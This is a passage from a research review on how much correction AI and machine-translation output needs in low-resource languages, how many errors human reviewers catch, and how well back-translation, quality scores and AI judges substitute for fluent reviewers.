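| Hindi, India | 88 | 74 |
| Japanese, Japan | 111 | 77 |
| Mongolian, Mongolia | 132 | 118 |
| Hindi, Germany | 199 | 198 |

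Annotators changed far more pairs in Japanese and German than in Malagasy or Konkani, so the counts don't follow the amount of data in each language. Japanese also has more changes than Yoruba in the first column, but 32 of the Japanese changes affected only the English. Without English-only edits, the gap almost disappears.

The Filipino and Malagasy counts may be low because the output was good. GPT-5.5 had an easier task than translation, since it started with a correct Malagasy sentence and mainly had to replace names. Even if its work was nearly perfect, that is weak evidence of how well it would translate a medical leaflet into Malagasy.

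The annotators may also have been lenient. They had to tick a box to confirm each pair, which makes accidental skipping less likely but doesn't prove they read closely. They took 4 to 12 hours to review the 200 pairs, or about one to four minutes per pair. That range alone doesn't show whether the annotators who changed the least were also the fastest.

Alternatively, some annotators may have corrected only mistakes while others polished the style. The Hindi results suggest that something besides the language matters a great deal. The same model adapted the same sentences in Hindi for both countries, but annotators changed 88 pairs for India and 199 for Germany. Either German settings are much harder to write about in Hindi or the reviewing standards differed.

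A fairly cheap experiment could separate these explanations. Two more Malagasy speakers would review the 200 pairs without seeing the first annotator's decisions. All three would then mark each change as necessary or optional, and review a new batch containing planted errors.

| Explanation | Planted errors | Necessary changes to the original pairs | Optional changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| The output was good | First annotator catches most | Few from anyone | Few from anyone |
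| The first annotator was lenient | First annotator misses many | Many from the new reviewers | Could be few or many |
| Reviewers have different habits | Everyone catches most | Few from anyone | Many from some reviewers |

Based on the times in *CULTIVAR*, each new reviewer would need about a day to reread the original pairs. Without this check, the Filipino and Malagasy counts show only that one person in each language was satisfied.

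### Hindi, Mizo and Manipuri

A better comparison would use the same source text in every language and record time as well as edits. Meetei, Singh and colleagues (2020) did this in *English to Manipuri and Mizo Post-Editing Effort*, using 200 sentences from a newspaper in Manipur, a state in northeast India. Manipuri is the main language there, and Mizo is the main language of neighbouring Mizoram. For each of these languages, two students who were native speakers corrected the machine's drafts, keeping as much of the text as they could. Seven translation students corrected German drafts as a control.

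The table gives averages. Editing effort is a score from 0 to 100 that depends on how many words the editor changed.

| Language | Source of the drafts | Editing effort | Seconds per sentence | Seconds per word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manipuri | Own system, 18,070 sentence pairs | 76 | 401 | 16.1 |
| Mizo | Own system, 7,500 sentence pairs | 75 | 91 | 3.5 |
| Hindi | Google Translate | 2 | 72 | 2.9 |
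| German | DeepL | 7 | 49 | – |

This is the clearest measurement of how much more correction low-resource languages can need. The editors had to rewrite most of the Manipuri and Mizo drafts and hardly changed the Hindi ones. Editing time did not rise in proportion to the amount of editing. Mizo needed over 30 times as much editing as Hindi but took only 20% more time per word. Manipuri needed about as much editing as Mizo but took more than four times as long.

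Meetei and colleagues attribute part of Manipuri's slowness to typing. The editors had to write Manipuri in Bengali script, although people in Manipur mostly use Roman letters in daily life. In a separate test, the Manipuri editors took 4.8 seconds to type a word in Bengali script and 2.6 seconds to type an English one. Even if they retyped every word, that 2.2-second difference would explain less than a fifth of the 12.6-second gap between Manipuri and Mizo. Manipuri grammar may account for some of the rest, since it attaches articles and prepositions to nouns as suffixes. With only two editors per language, the gap could also reflect differences between individuals. The researchers didn't assess the corrected texts, so the Mizo editors may have been faster because they accepted rougher results.

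The drafts also came from very different systems. No commercial system offered Manipuri or Mizo at the time, so the researchers built their own from tiny datasets. They used an older statistical method because a neural network trained on the same Manipuri data did even worse. The large difference in editing effort is therefore between drafts from a small laboratory system and drafts from Google's 2020 system. It shows how much more editing drafts need when a language has no decent translation system, which is less common now than it was then.

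### Basque in 2014 and Sinhala in 2026

An older experiment shows that even weak drafts can save some time. In the 2014 paper *Comparison of post-editing productivity between professional translators and lay users*, Aranberri, Labaka and colleagues timed six professionals and six university staff working from English into Basque, which they considered a low-resource language. Each person translated one text of about 1,200 words from scratch and corrected a machine draft of another. The statistical system that produced the drafts was trained on 1.3 million sentence pairs.

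Drafts made the professionals 18% faster and the staff 12% faster on average. The type of text mattered more than the participants' training. For descriptions of computer science courses, drafts made the professionals 28% faster and the staff 45% faster. For science news, they made the professionals 6% faster but the staff 19% slower. Two of the professionals were slower overall with drafts.

The Basque professionals translated about 350 words an hour from scratch, almost the same as the Hindi translators whom Ahsan and colleagues timed in 2021. With machine drafts to correct, the Basque professionals reached about 410 words an hour, while the Hindi translators reached 979. The texts and translators differed too, but the most obvious difference was that the Hindi drafts came from a much newer neural system.

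*Confident but Wrong* (Wijesiri, de Silva and colleagues, 2026) may have the best set of professional corrections for current low-resource languages. It contains about 66,000 English–Sinhala items and 39,000 English–Tamil items, each pairing a machine draft with a professional's correction. Sinhala has less data than Tamil (class 2 versus class 3 on the six-class scale of language data), so it should need more correction. All the drafts in this table came from Google Translate, and the table reports word edits as HTER.

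| Type of text | HTER, Sinhala | HTER, Tamil | Left unchanged, Sinhala | Left unchanged, Tamil |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Literature | 26% | 27% | 30% | 42% |
| News | 10% | 20% | 51% | 44% |
| Wikipedia | 15% | 13% | 25% | 41% |
| Mathematics | 23% | 24% | 29% | 25% |
| Health | 42% | 7% | 13% | 69% |

Sinhala needed half as much editing as Tamil in news and six times as much in health. In the other three categories, the two languages needed nearly the same amount. The Sinhala and Tamil sets differ in size, so their sentences are not all the same, and some of these gaps may come from differences in the texts or translators. Still, the type of text affected the amount of editing at least as much as the language did.

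Many of the edits were also optional. The project allowed translators to improve the style. Wijesiri and colleagues used GPT-5.2 to classify a sample of 200 literary items, and it labelled 49.5% of the corrections as purely stylistic. Three native speakers checked 100 of the literary items and agreed with one another fairly well (a kappa of 0.70, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect).

The choice of translation system made a bigger difference than the language. The researchers also had translators correct Sinhala drafts from NLLB, an open translation model from Meta. HTER rose to 61%, and the translators left only 2% of these drafts unchanged. Google had translated different sentences, so this isn't a strict comparison. On the same Tamil news sentences, NLLB's drafts differed from the corrected text by 48% and Google's by 21%. That comparison favours Google, because translators made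 the corrected text by editing Google's drafts.

### Correcting transcripts of endangered languages

For languages with very little written text, researchers more often time the correction of speech transcripts than of translations. Linguists who document endangered languages record speakers and transcribe every word, and speech recognition can supply a first draft. The reviewer checks the draft against the recording and may have to replay the recording several times, so transcript correction times don't apply directly to translation.

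Taguchi, Takubo and Chiang (2026), in *Automatic Speech Recognition for Documenting Endangered Languages*, tested this with Ikema, a language of Okinawa in Japan with about 1,300 speakers. They trained a recogniser on about six hours of speech and asked two people to transcribe 218 seconds of a new recording. Each person transcribed one half from scratch and corrected the recogniser's draft of the other half. One transcriber had worked on Ikema for 19 years, and the other had studied it for less than a year.

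Drafts made the expert 19% faster and the learner 23% faster. Adjusted for the slightly different lengths of the two halves of the audio, the expert's time fell from 6.3 to 5.4 minutes per minute of speech, and the learner's from 17.2 to 13.6. The expert without a draft was more than twice as fast as the learner with one. This sample of two people and under four minutes of audio is too small to establish a typical saving, but it shows how much the time needed can depend on who is available to do the work.

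Ikema also shows why edit counts can be misleading in a language without standard spelling. The two people's finished transcripts differed in 17% of their characters and 46% of their words. One person omitted many false starts and repetitions that the other wrote down, and they placed spaces differently. The machine's draft differed from their versions in 25% to 30% of characters, or about 20% if minor spelling differences are ignored, so much of what looked like machine error was a matter of convention.

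Savings in other projects range from nothing to a factor of six:

- *Yan-nhangu, an Aboriginal language of northern Australia.* In *Linguistically Informed Tokenization Improves ASR for Underresourced Languages* (2025), one researcher corrected four minutes of transcribed speech at five minutes per minute. The same person estimated that working from scratch had taken about 15. But five minutes is also the fastest rate for unassisted transcription, so an easy recording could explain part of the gain.
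- *Neo-Aramaic.* The transcribers in *NoLoR* (2024) worked up to 6.3 times faster with a draft on long, difficult recordings. They also noticed that a draft made them more likely to think they had finished too early and leave mistakes, which they had to fix later.
- *Recordings for language revival.* In *Automated speech tools for helping communities process restricted-access corpora for language revival efforts* (2022), automatic drafts cut the work on a 30-minute recording from 2.95 hours to 2.36. Nearly all of the saving came from transcribing the English commentary. Marking where each language was spoken took almost as long as before.
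- *Portuguese.* A test in *What shall we do with an hour of data?* (2021) gave the person correcting the draft the right answer to copy from. Correcting and typing from scratch were equally fast, at 6.7 characters a second, and the worst drafts took up most of the correction time.

The Neo-Aramaic transcribers' experience is direct evidence that low edit counts can come from inattention. If they had stopped after their first pass, they would have recorded faster work and fewer corrections but left more errors in the text.

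Skilled transcribers of Yoloxóchitl Mixtec, an Indigenous language of Mexico, are scarce, so in *Leveraging End-to-End ASR for Endangered Language Documentation* (2021), Shi, Amith and colleagues have novices correct the machine's drafts. In *End-to-End Automatic Speech Recognition*, Amith, Shi and Castillo García argue that projects like this should judge speech recognition by practical results outside the system itself. The Ikema test supports this view, since a draft with errors in a quarter of its characters still saved both people time.

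### How much more correction is plausible

A bad draft can only slow a translator so much, because the translator can delete it and start again. The Hindi translators worked about 2.7 times as fast with drafts as without, so with useless drafts they would take about 2.7 times as long as they did with good ones, plus the time spent on each draft before giving up on it. In the six languages that Sarti and colleagues timed, translators worked 1.3 to 2.2 times as fast with Google's drafts as without. Correction took five times as long in Manipuri as in Hindi, so poor drafts are unlikely to be the only cause. The editors' speed, the script or the difficulty of the language probably contributed too.

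There is good evidence that output in low-resource languages needs far more editing where translation systems are poor, as they were for Manipuri and Mizo in 2020. There is much weaker evidence that correcting it takes far more time. Among the translation experiments described here, only the Manipuri one measured a large increase in time, and it had two editors. None of the timed experiments covers an African language. The claim that Somali output takes longer to correct is inferred from the high error rate in Seattle, which can't show how many hours the corrections would take.

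Where the drafts are better, the data don't support a general rule that languages with less data need more correction. Sinhala news is the strongest counterexample, because professionals corrected more than 16,000 items and changed less than in Tamil, a language with more data. The Filipino and Malagasy counts also contradict the rule, but they are much weaker evidence because each depends on one person's judgment of sentences that were already mostly correct.

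## How many errors reviewers catch in different languages

The low edit counts in Filipino and Malagasy don't show how many errors the reviewers missed. An error that nobody notices takes no time to correct and stays in the text, so a careless reviewer looks more efficient than a careful one. Judging what a review achieved requires the detection rate, the share of existing errors that the reviewer noticed.

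### How researchers measure detection

To calculate a detection rate, researchers need to know which errors the text contained. They can plant errors themselves, ask several people to review the same text independently, or compare a reviewer's work with an expert panel's.

Researchers can plant errors in a text so that they know how many there are to find. If they insert 20 wrong numbers and a reviewer corrects 12, the detection rate for wrong numbers is 60%. But the result applies only to the kinds of error planted, which may be easier or harder to spot than the ones AI systems make. Planting errors also requires someone who writes the language well.

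Independent review uses the errors already in the text to estimate the total. Suppose one reviewer marks 30 errors, a second marks 24, and 18 appear on both lists. The second reviewer caught 18 of the first one's 30, a detection rate of about 60%. If 24 errors are 60% of the total, the text contains about 40. Together the reviewers marked 36, so they both missed about four. This calculation assumes that errors caught by one reviewer are no easier than average for the other to catch. But both tend to find the obvious errors and miss the subtle ones, so the true total is probably higher.

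An expert panel can filter out personal preferences. In *QE4PE*, the experiment with Italian and Dutch translators, three professionals per language corrected the same drafts, and the researchers treated a word as faulty if at least two of them had changed it. But a reviewer gets no credit for catching an error that the panel overlooked. A panel also needs several qualified people, which is a serious obstacle in a language with few of them.

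Even professionals miss many errors. In *MQM Re-Annotation*, Riley, Deutsch and colleagues (2025) gave professional translators machine-translated news in which someone had already marked the errors. The translators could delete, change or add marks. The table shows what they did per 100 original marks.

| | Chinese–English | English–German |
|---|---|---|
| Added when rereading their own work | 30 | 41 |
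| Added when checking a colleague's work | 59 | 55 |
| Deleted when checking a colleague's work | 25 | 21 |

If the colleague who checked was always right, the original translator had caught 56% of the errors in Chinese–English and 59% in English–German. The true rates could be lower, since the colleague will have missed errors too, or higher, if some of the errors the colleague added were matters of taste. Taste probably plays some part. In *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation* (2026), the words that different people marked as faulty overlapped by at most 0.51, where 1 means identical marks. Agreement was extremely low for rare types of error.

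Riley and colleagues also tested whether translators trust existing marks too much by marking some correct words as serious errors. The translators left 13% of these false marks unchanged in Chinese–English and 25% in English–German. A few translators kept many of the false marks, including one who kept 79% of the ones they saw.

### Planted errors in Italian and Dutch

*QE4PE* involved 42 professional translators. Twenty-four of them, half working in each language, corrected the drafts in the main experiment, and the others served on the panels or judged the results. The texts were biomedical abstracts and social media posts. Each of the 24 worked under one of four conditions:

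- no highlighting
- highlights on the words that the expert panel had changed
- highlights from a model trained on human error marks
- highlights where the translation system itself was uncertain

The researchers planted the same 13 serious errors in both languages. Translators without highlights corrected 44% of them, and those with highlights corrected 60% to 63%. One planted error changed a medical finding of no significant differences to one of significant differences. Three of the six translators without highlights fixed it, as did seven of the 18 with highlights. Only one of the six without highlights corrected a pair of swapped numbers.

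The uncertainty-based highlights covered all 13 errors in both languages, yet translators who saw them still left 40% uncorrected. Most translators said the highlights had not helped them find errors they would otherwise have missed, although the measured difference was substantial. With 13 errors and six translators per condition, these percentages are rough.

The published results for planted errors combine Italian and Dutch. Readers can compare the two languages using a sample of 148 segments in which other professionals counted the errors before and after correction. The counts are averages over the three translators in each condition.

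| | Italian | Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Share of text changed without highlights | 5% | 14% |
| Share of text changed with highlights | 12–16% | 9–11% |
| Major errors in the machine draft | 55 | 39 |
| Major errors left, no highlights | 19 | 24 |
| Major errors left, panel's highlights | 6 | 32 |
| Major errors left, trained model's highlights | 28 | 30 |
| Major errors left, uncertainty highlights | 42 | 18 |

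Without highlights, the Dutch translators changed nearly three times as much text as the Italians but left more major errors. Major errors fell by 65% in Italian and 38% in Dutch, so the amount of editing was a poor guide to what the review achieved. Translators can also introduce errors, so these reductions only approximate detection rates.

With highlights, Italian translators edited more than twice as much as without them, while Dutch translators edited about a third less. Results with the uncertainty highlights were the worst in Italian and the best in Dutch. *QE4PE* suggests that cultural differences may affect how translators respond to highlights. But each condition had only three translators per language, and different people judged the two languages, so the results could easily reflect the individuals involved.

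No type of highlight made translators consistently faster. Compared with their own later work without highlights, two-thirds of the translators were slower on biomedical texts, some taking twice as long. The same proportion were faster on social media posts, by up to three times. The effect on time was minimal in Dutch. It was statistically significant in Italian, but its direction is unclear because the paper describes an increase in speed while the coefficients in its regression table imply longer editing times.

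Faster translators did not produce noticeably worse texts. This gives some reassurance that the fast translators in the Hindi experiment, who accepted many sentences unchanged, were not careless.

### Errors that native speakers passed over

*JuICE* (2026) studied original AI writing instead of translation. The researchers asked three AI models for stories, ideas and practical advice set in the United States, South Korea, Indonesia and Bangladesh. The models answered in English and in each country's main language, producing 150 responses for each of the seven combinations of country and language.

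Forty-four native speakers from the four countries looked for errors of language or culture. One response, for example, treated the scent of jasmine as a sign of peace, although many Indonesians associate it with death and spirits. Two annotators and two AI models, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1, independently marked each response. Both annotators then checked each other's marks and the models' marks. The final dataset contains the 7,470 errors that remained after these checks.

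The paper doesn't report how many of these errors people missed at first, but its other figures allow an estimate. In Bengali, the average annotator marked 2.92 errors per response, and the other annotator confirmed 87% of them, or about 2.55. The final dataset has 11.56 errors per Bengali response, so the average annotator found about 22% of them. If the two annotators never marked the same error, they found 44% between them and missed 56%. If they marked some of the same errors, they missed more.

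| Country and language | Valid errors per response | Found by one annotator | Missed by both, at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, English | 4.4 | 35% | 29% |
| Indonesia, Indonesian | 8.2 | 30% | 40% |
| Indonesia, English | 6.0 | 26% | 49% |
| South Korea, English | 6.7 | 25% | 51% |
| Bangladesh, Bengali | 11.6 | 22% | 56% |
| South Korea, Korean | 7.4 | 21% | 58% |
| Bangladesh, English | 5.4 | 13% | 73% |

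These estimates treat the published averages as marks per annotator. If the averages covered both annotators together, the confirmed marks for the United States would add up to fewer errors than the dataset contains.

The percentages depend heavily on how many errors the AI models proposed, because every confirmed proposal that people had not already marked counts as a human miss. Gemini marked 9.5 errors per Bengali response but only 1.6 per American one. People also confirmed the models' marks more readily (84% to 93%) than each other's (64% to 87%). The models may have marked clearer mistakes. But if annotators deferred to them, as some translators did with Riley and colleagues' false marks, the table overstates how much people missed. However, it also leaves out any error that neither people nor models noticed.

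The differences between rows are therefore weak evidence about the languages themselves. Annotators found a smaller share of the valid errors in Korean than in Indonesian, although Korean has more labelled data. Reading in their own language instead of English helped annotators in Indonesia and Bangladesh but not in South Korea. There is stronger evidence that one careful reading by a native speaker missed most of the valid errors in every setting.

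The researchers also suggest that obvious mistakes may distract people from subtle ones. About 60% of the errors people found in Bengali were obvious language mistakes, such as wrong grammar or vocabulary. Only 36% took more interpretation to recognise, such as an awkward tone or a misused symbol, compared with 70% in American English. If the suggestion is right, poor output gives reviewers more errors to correct and makes the subtle ones harder to notice. But the Bengali responses may simply have contained a larger proportion of obvious mistakes.

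### How confident wording affects the decision to check

A reviewer can also miss an error by deciding not to check. *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou, 2025) examines how this decision depends on the way an AI system expresses certainty.

Three models first answered 7,494 multiple-choice exam questions in English, French, German, Japanese and Mandarin, with a phrase such as "I think" or "I'm sure" in each answer. Native-level speakers rated how certain the phrases sounded. Of the answers that GPT-4o gave with strong certainty, 11% were wrong in English and 15% to 18% in the other languages.

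The researchers then recruited 45 bilingual people for each of French, German and Japanese. Each person saw 30 difficult geography questions in English and 30 in the other language. For each question, they saw the opening words of an AI answer, but not the answer itself, and chose whether to rely on the AI or look the answer up. Because the same people worked in both languages, a group's general trust in AI could not explain a difference between its two languages. The researchers left out Mandarin at this stage because the models produced too few uncertain phrases in it.

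| | English | French | German | Japanese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confident GPT-4o answers that were wrong | 11% | 16% | 15% | 15% |
| Confident answers that people relied on | 66% | 55% | 62% | 79% |
| Estimated risk of relying on a wrong answer | 7% | 9% | 10% | 12% |

The last row is the product of the two rows above it. It is only a rough estimate because the error rates come from exam questions and the reliance rates from geography questions.

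GPT-4o used uncertain phrases far more often in Japanese than in English, but people still relied more on the Japanese answers, whether the wording was confident or uncertain. Japanese speakers often hedge out of habit, so a phrase like "I think" may be a weaker warning. In German, people relied on confident phrases less than in English, and in French they relied on both kinds about as much as in English. People relied even more on answers with no such phrase than on confident ones.

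The experiment by Rathi and colleagues shows that a warning phrase that works in English may not work as well in another language. It didn't test whether participants could recognise a wrong answer, and they were freer to skip the check than a paid reviewer who must read every page. The researchers studied only high-resource languages, because crowdworkers were easiest to find for those, and they expect that the risks may differ in low-resource languages.

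### When reviewers disagree about what is correct

All these measurements depend on people agreeing about what counts as an error, but some languages have no settled standard. Two spellings of a word may both be common, or vocabulary and grammar may vary by region. A language may also lack agreed technical terms, so one reviewer might accept a borrowed English term for a medical device while another replaces it with a local coinage. Each may record the other's choice as an error.

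The two people who transcribed Ikema, which has no standard spelling, differed in 46% of their words. Clear instructions can prevent some of this disagreement. *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025) describes an annual contest between translation systems. Its organisers specify the script or variety where it matters. They list Serbian in Cyrillic separately from Serbian in Latin letters, and ask for Egyptian Arabic and Kenyan Maasai. If an organisation asks only for "Arabic", each reviewer has to decide which variety counts as correct.

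Disagreements also take time to settle. In the medical translation ratings described earlier, pairs of experts disagreed on 30% of items in Yoruba and 1% in French. If a pair needed three minutes to discuss each disagreement, the two Yoruba experts would spend a combined three hours per 100 items, and the two French experts six minutes.

Low agreement between reviewers can also waste their work. In *SSA-COMET*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) had two native speakers per language score machine translations of news in 13 African languages, with both scoring 300 of the translations. Agreement in Zulu, Igbo and Lingala was too low for the researchers to use those languages for testing. After removing unreliable scores, they had 1,501 training examples in Igbo and 1,905 in Zulu, compared with more than 4,400 in each of the other ten languages with training data.

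But agreement isn't always lower in languages with less data. *Halluverse-M³* (Abdaljalil, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) and *HalluVerse25* (2025) both asked two native speakers per language to classify false statements that a model had inserted into correct text. Agreement was high in every language, and English had the highest agreement in only one of the two studies. The table compares these results with agreement on other tasks. Kappa is agreement corrected for chance, and a rank correlation of 1 means that two people ranked the translations in the same order of quality.

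| Task | Measure | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Classifying inserted falsehoods (2026) | Kappa | English 0.83, Arabic 0.79, Turkish 0.76, Hindi 0.74 |
| Classifying inserted falsehoods (2025) | Kappa | Turkish 0.81, English 0.75, Arabic 0.72 |
| Rating how certain a phrase sounds | Kappa | English 0.45, French 0.44, German 0.38, Japanese 0.37, Mandarin 0.26 |
| Confirming another person's error marks | Share confirmed | Bengali 87%, Korean 79%, Indonesian 72%, US English 64% |
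| Scoring news translations | Rank correlation | Kikuyu 0.78, Twi 0.77, Luo 0.72, Amharic 0.65, Wolof 0.65, Ewe 0.61, Emakhuwa 0.58, Yoruba 0.52, Kinyarwanda 0.51, Hausa 0.48, Lingala 0.34, Igbo 0.25, Zulu 0.11 |

The task seems to matter at least as much as the language. Reviewers can classify an inserted falsehood fairly easily when they have the original text beside it, but this doesn't show whether they would have noticed it without help. Judging tone or cultural fit depends more on opinion, which may be why Americans confirmed the smallest share of each other's marks.

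Unsettled norms also probably don't explain why agreement varied among the African languages. Zulu had the lowest agreement even though its translations were generally better than those in Kikuyu, which had the highest. When most translations are good, two people have to rank them on small differences, so their rankings will match less well. In Kikuyu, the gap between a good translation and a bad one was probably easier to see. Li and colleagues screened their evaluators for agreement beforehand, so ordinary reviewers might agree less often than these evaluators did.

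*Combining Distantly Supervised Models with In Context Learning* (2025) reports another high result. Native speakers corrected machine translations in several languages, including Tulu, a language of southern India with little digital text. A second speaker of each language judged 100 of the sentences and agreed with the first 91% of the time on average. This figure is not adjusted for chance agreement, which could account for much of it because most of the machine translations had needed no correction.

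Many projects can't measure disagreement between reviewers because they employ only one per language. *Quantifying the Impact of Translation Errors on Multilingual LLM Evaluation*, for example, used one professional for each of nine European languages. This saves money, but any unusual habits a reviewer has will affect the results.

### The lack of detection experiments in low-resource languages

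There appears to be no controlled experiment on how many errors reviewers catch in a low-resource language. The planted-error results come from Italian and Dutch, the repeated reviews from Chinese–English and English–German, and the reliance experiments from four high-resource languages. Bengali and Indonesian, both in *JuICE*, have less labelled data than those languages but a strong presence online. Reviewers plausibly miss more errors in a language whose AI output is poor or whose norms are unsettled, but nobody seems to have measured this.

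*How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate across Languages?* (2025) shows why such experiments are hard to run. The researchers wanted AI models to write and label test material containing false statements, but even the best models wrote too badly in languages such as Amharic, Aymara and Hausa. The researchers also struggled to find people to compare answers with English Wikipedia pages, since they had to speak English as well as their own language. Most of those who passed the screening test left because the task took so much effort, although it paid $14 an hour.

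People can write the test material instead, and some projects already have a suitable group of reviewers. For *AFRIDOC-MT* (2025), three native speakers of each of five African languages marked errors in machine-translated health and technology documents. Each person reviewed 80 documents, and all three reviewed the same 30, enough to estimate how many errors one person misses that the others catch. Planting a few dozen errors in the shared documents would directly measure how many errors reviewers catch, and planting the same errors in documents in a high-resource language would allow a comparison.

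## Translation tools and AI judges as substitutes for fluent reviewers

Where few people read a language, an organisation may try to check AI output without them. It can translate the output into English for an English speaker to read, use a quality estimation program to predict how good a translation is, or have an AI judge grade the output.

An English speaker who distrusts a Somali leaflet can only withhold it or pass it to someone who reads Somali, because they can't correct it themselves. Translation tools and AI judges therefore save a fluent reviewer's time only on outputs that pass the check, and the main danger is that a faulty one passes.

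### Translating the output back into English

If the original text was in English, a reviewer can check a machine translation of it by having the output machine-translated back into English and comparing the two English versions. This is called back-translation. A difference between the versions may come from either translation, and the second translation can also hide a mistake in the first.

| | Hidden error | Invented error |
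|---|---|---|
| English original | Call the doctor if the discharge turns green. | Your son has a cold. |
| Spanish translation | Llame al médico si el alta se vuelve verde. | Su hijo está constipado. |
| What a reader in Spain understands | Call the doctor if the release from hospital turns green. | Your son has a cold. |
| Back-translation | Call the doctor if the discharge turns green. | Your son is constipated. |
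| English speaker's likely verdict | Correct | Wrong |

In the first example, the system used "alta", which means release from hospital, when it needed "secreción", the fluid from a wound. Both can be translated as "discharge", so the back-translation matches the original exactly and an English speaker would approve the error. Word-for-word translations of idioms can go unnoticed in the same way, because they make little sense in Spanish but translate back into the original idiom. In the second example, the Spanish is fine but the back-translation introduced a mistake, so an English speaker would reject a good translation.

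False alarms are probably more common in low-resource languages, because translation out of them is poor too. Cheng, Gaber and colleagues (*Skill Issue*, 2026) used the open translation model NLLB to translate a collection of text-based games for testing AI models into more than 140 such languages. The games contain roughly 1,000 short pieces of text. When the researchers compared back-translations with the English originals, they found 108 apparent errors in Hausa, 162 in Yoruba and 317 in Twi. They concluded that almost none were real, but they relied on an AI judge for this.

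When an AI system writes its answer directly in Yoruba, there is no English original to compare it with, so a reviewer who can't read Yoruba must rely on an English translation that may change the tone. For *Pushback in a Haystack* (2026), a study of how AI models respond to users' false statements, one researcher labelled phrases of praise and disagreement in English translations of the answers. Native speakers then corrected the labels against the original text. Both German annotators rejected the praise label for certain adjectives, including "praxisnah", which had been translated as "practical". An English speaker might also miss cultural mistakes, such as using jasmine to suggest peace in an Indonesian text.

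### Predicting quality with a score

A quality estimation system scores a translation against the original, and some also mark the words they predict are wrong. Developers train these systems on translations that people have rated or corrected. Such data can be scarce, as it was for Igbo in *SSA-COMET*.

A score is of little use to a doctor without some indication of what counts as good enough. Mehandru, Agrawal and colleagues (2023), in *Physician Detection of Clinical Harm in Machine Translation*, used a system whose scores run from −1 to 1. They had a bilingual physician assess 125 translated sentences and used the results to divide the scores into three labels:

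- above 0.101, the translation is consistent with the original
- from 0.072 to 0.101, it keeps most of the meaning
- below 0.072, it keeps only some of the meaning

They then applied the labels to 28 sentences from emergency department discharge instructions, which Google Translate had translated into Chinese. Three bilingual physicians had judged whether each translation was adequate and how much clinical risk it posed.

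| Label | Sentences | Inadequate translations | Moderate to life-threatening risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consistent | 14 | 4 | 2 |
| Most of the meaning | 10 | 6 | 5 |
| Only some of the meaning | 4 | 3 | 2 |

A hospital that handed out only the "consistent" translations would give patients two of the nine risky sentences and withhold five adequate ones. If it also handed out the middle group, patients would get seven of the nine risky sentences.

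The middle label covers less than 2% of the scale but contains more than a third of the sentences, so a small shift in scores would change many labels. Scores do shift between languages. In DivEMT, Dutch drafts scored lowest on a similar measure even though they saved translators the most time. So the Chinese cut-offs may be wrong for Somali, and setting new ones requires a Somali reader.

### Experiments with people who can't read the translation

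Mehandru and colleagues also tested whether these labels help doctors decide. They recruited 65 physicians who knew no Chinese and showed them the 28 sentences with their translations. The physicians decided whether to give each translation to a patient who reads only Chinese, and rated their confidence. They then went through the same sentences again, 30 physicians with the quality labels and 35 with a back-translation.

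The researchers scored each decision on whether it was correct and how confident the physician was. The group with quality labels did significantly better overall, but the group with back-translations was better at catching the most dangerous errors, probably because a back-translation can show a physician what went wrong, while a label gives only a general grade.

The bilingual physicians rated the Chinese translation of one sentence about epilepsy drugs as life-threatening. It literally gave the diagnosis as "seizure of seizure" and the prescription as "one week of Clonazepam-am-bridge". Doctors use "bridge" for a short course of medicine that covers a gap in treatment, and the system had apparently joined the word to the drug's name. Quality estimation gave this sentence its lowest label. It did less well with the two sentences in the next most serious category, which it put in the middle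 group.

The experiment had no group that went through the sentences twice without help, so some of the improvement on the second attempt could come from practice, though this doesn't affect the comparison between the two groups. The researchers also chose many sentences that were likely to be mistranslated. In an earlier study they cite, Google Translate made potentially harmful errors in 8% of Chinese sentences and 2% of Spanish ones, so in ordinary use a doctor would see far more good translations and might become less careful.

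Ki, Duh and Carpuat (2025), in *Should I Share this Translation?*, compared more kinds of help. They asked 73 English speakers with little or no Spanish to imagine sharing official COVID-19 advice with a Spanish-speaking neighbour. For each of 20 translations, participants chose between sharing it as it was and getting a bilingual person to review it. They answered once without help and again with one of four aids:

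- coloured highlights on the Spanish words that a quality estimation system had marked as errors
- a short written assessment by a language model
- a back-translation
- a table of questions about the English text, answered once from the original and once from the back-translation

The table might show the question "How long should you stay at home?" with the answers "ten days" and "two days", so participants could see at once that something important had changed.

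Everything except the highlights significantly improved decisions, and the question table improved them more than either the highlights or the written assessment. Participants also found the table the most helpful and the least tiring. The highlights and written assessment made people change their minds more often, but more of those changes were from a right answer to a wrong one.

Highlights helped the professional translators in *QE4PE* correct more planted errors, but those translators could read the highlighted word and decide what was wrong with it. Someone who knows no Spanish learns only that a program flagged it.

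Even with help, only 25 of the 73 participants were right more than 70% of the time overall, on a task where guessing would give 50%. Participants were also better at recognising good translations than bad ones, whereas a safety check most needs to catch the bad ones. But the check was quick, with the median participant finishing in 15 minutes, or less than a minute per translation, despite judging each one twice.

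These results probably show the aids at their best. Spanish is one of the best-supported languages, and the back-translations were good. The researchers also created the errors themselves by altering human translations. A question table depends on back-translation too, so it would miss the "discharge" error. The answer to "What might turn green?" would be "the discharge" in both versions.

### AI judges and how often people check them

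An AI judge receives the output, some instructions and usually the original text or a correct answer. It returns a score, a pass or fail, or a category such as "wrong number", often with an explanation. It needs no training on rated translations in the language, so it can assess Twi or Igbo text immediately, but its accuracy has to be tested separately. When NVIDIA and AI4Bharat had native speakers check translated test questions in Indian languages, 26.9% of the questions the judge had passed were invalid.

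In *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge*, Doğruöz and colleagues (2026) looked at how often researchers do such tests. They searched a large archive of language-technology research and found 33 papers that used AI judges in multilingual or low-resource settings.

| How the researchers tested the judge | Papers |
|---|---|
| Against people's judgments or known correct answers, in at least one language | 23 |
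| Only for consistency with itself or other judges | 2 |
| Not at all | 8 |

A judge tested in "at least one language" may have been tested only in English. One team built a judge for dialogues in English, French, German, Italian and Chinese but compared it with human ratings only in English. Three of the eight papers with no such test used judges in low-resource languages, including one that graded answers in Yoruba and one that graded text in Nepali.

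When researchers tested AI judges on low-resource languages, the results were often poor. Doğruöz and colleagues cite one study in which judges agreed with people less often on Bengali and Odia. In another study they cite, GPT-4 tended to give higher scores than people did when the human reviewers disagreed with each other, especially in lower-resource languages and those with non-Latin scripts. Judges may also give higher scores to text from the same model, which is hard to avoid when only one or two models handle a language well.

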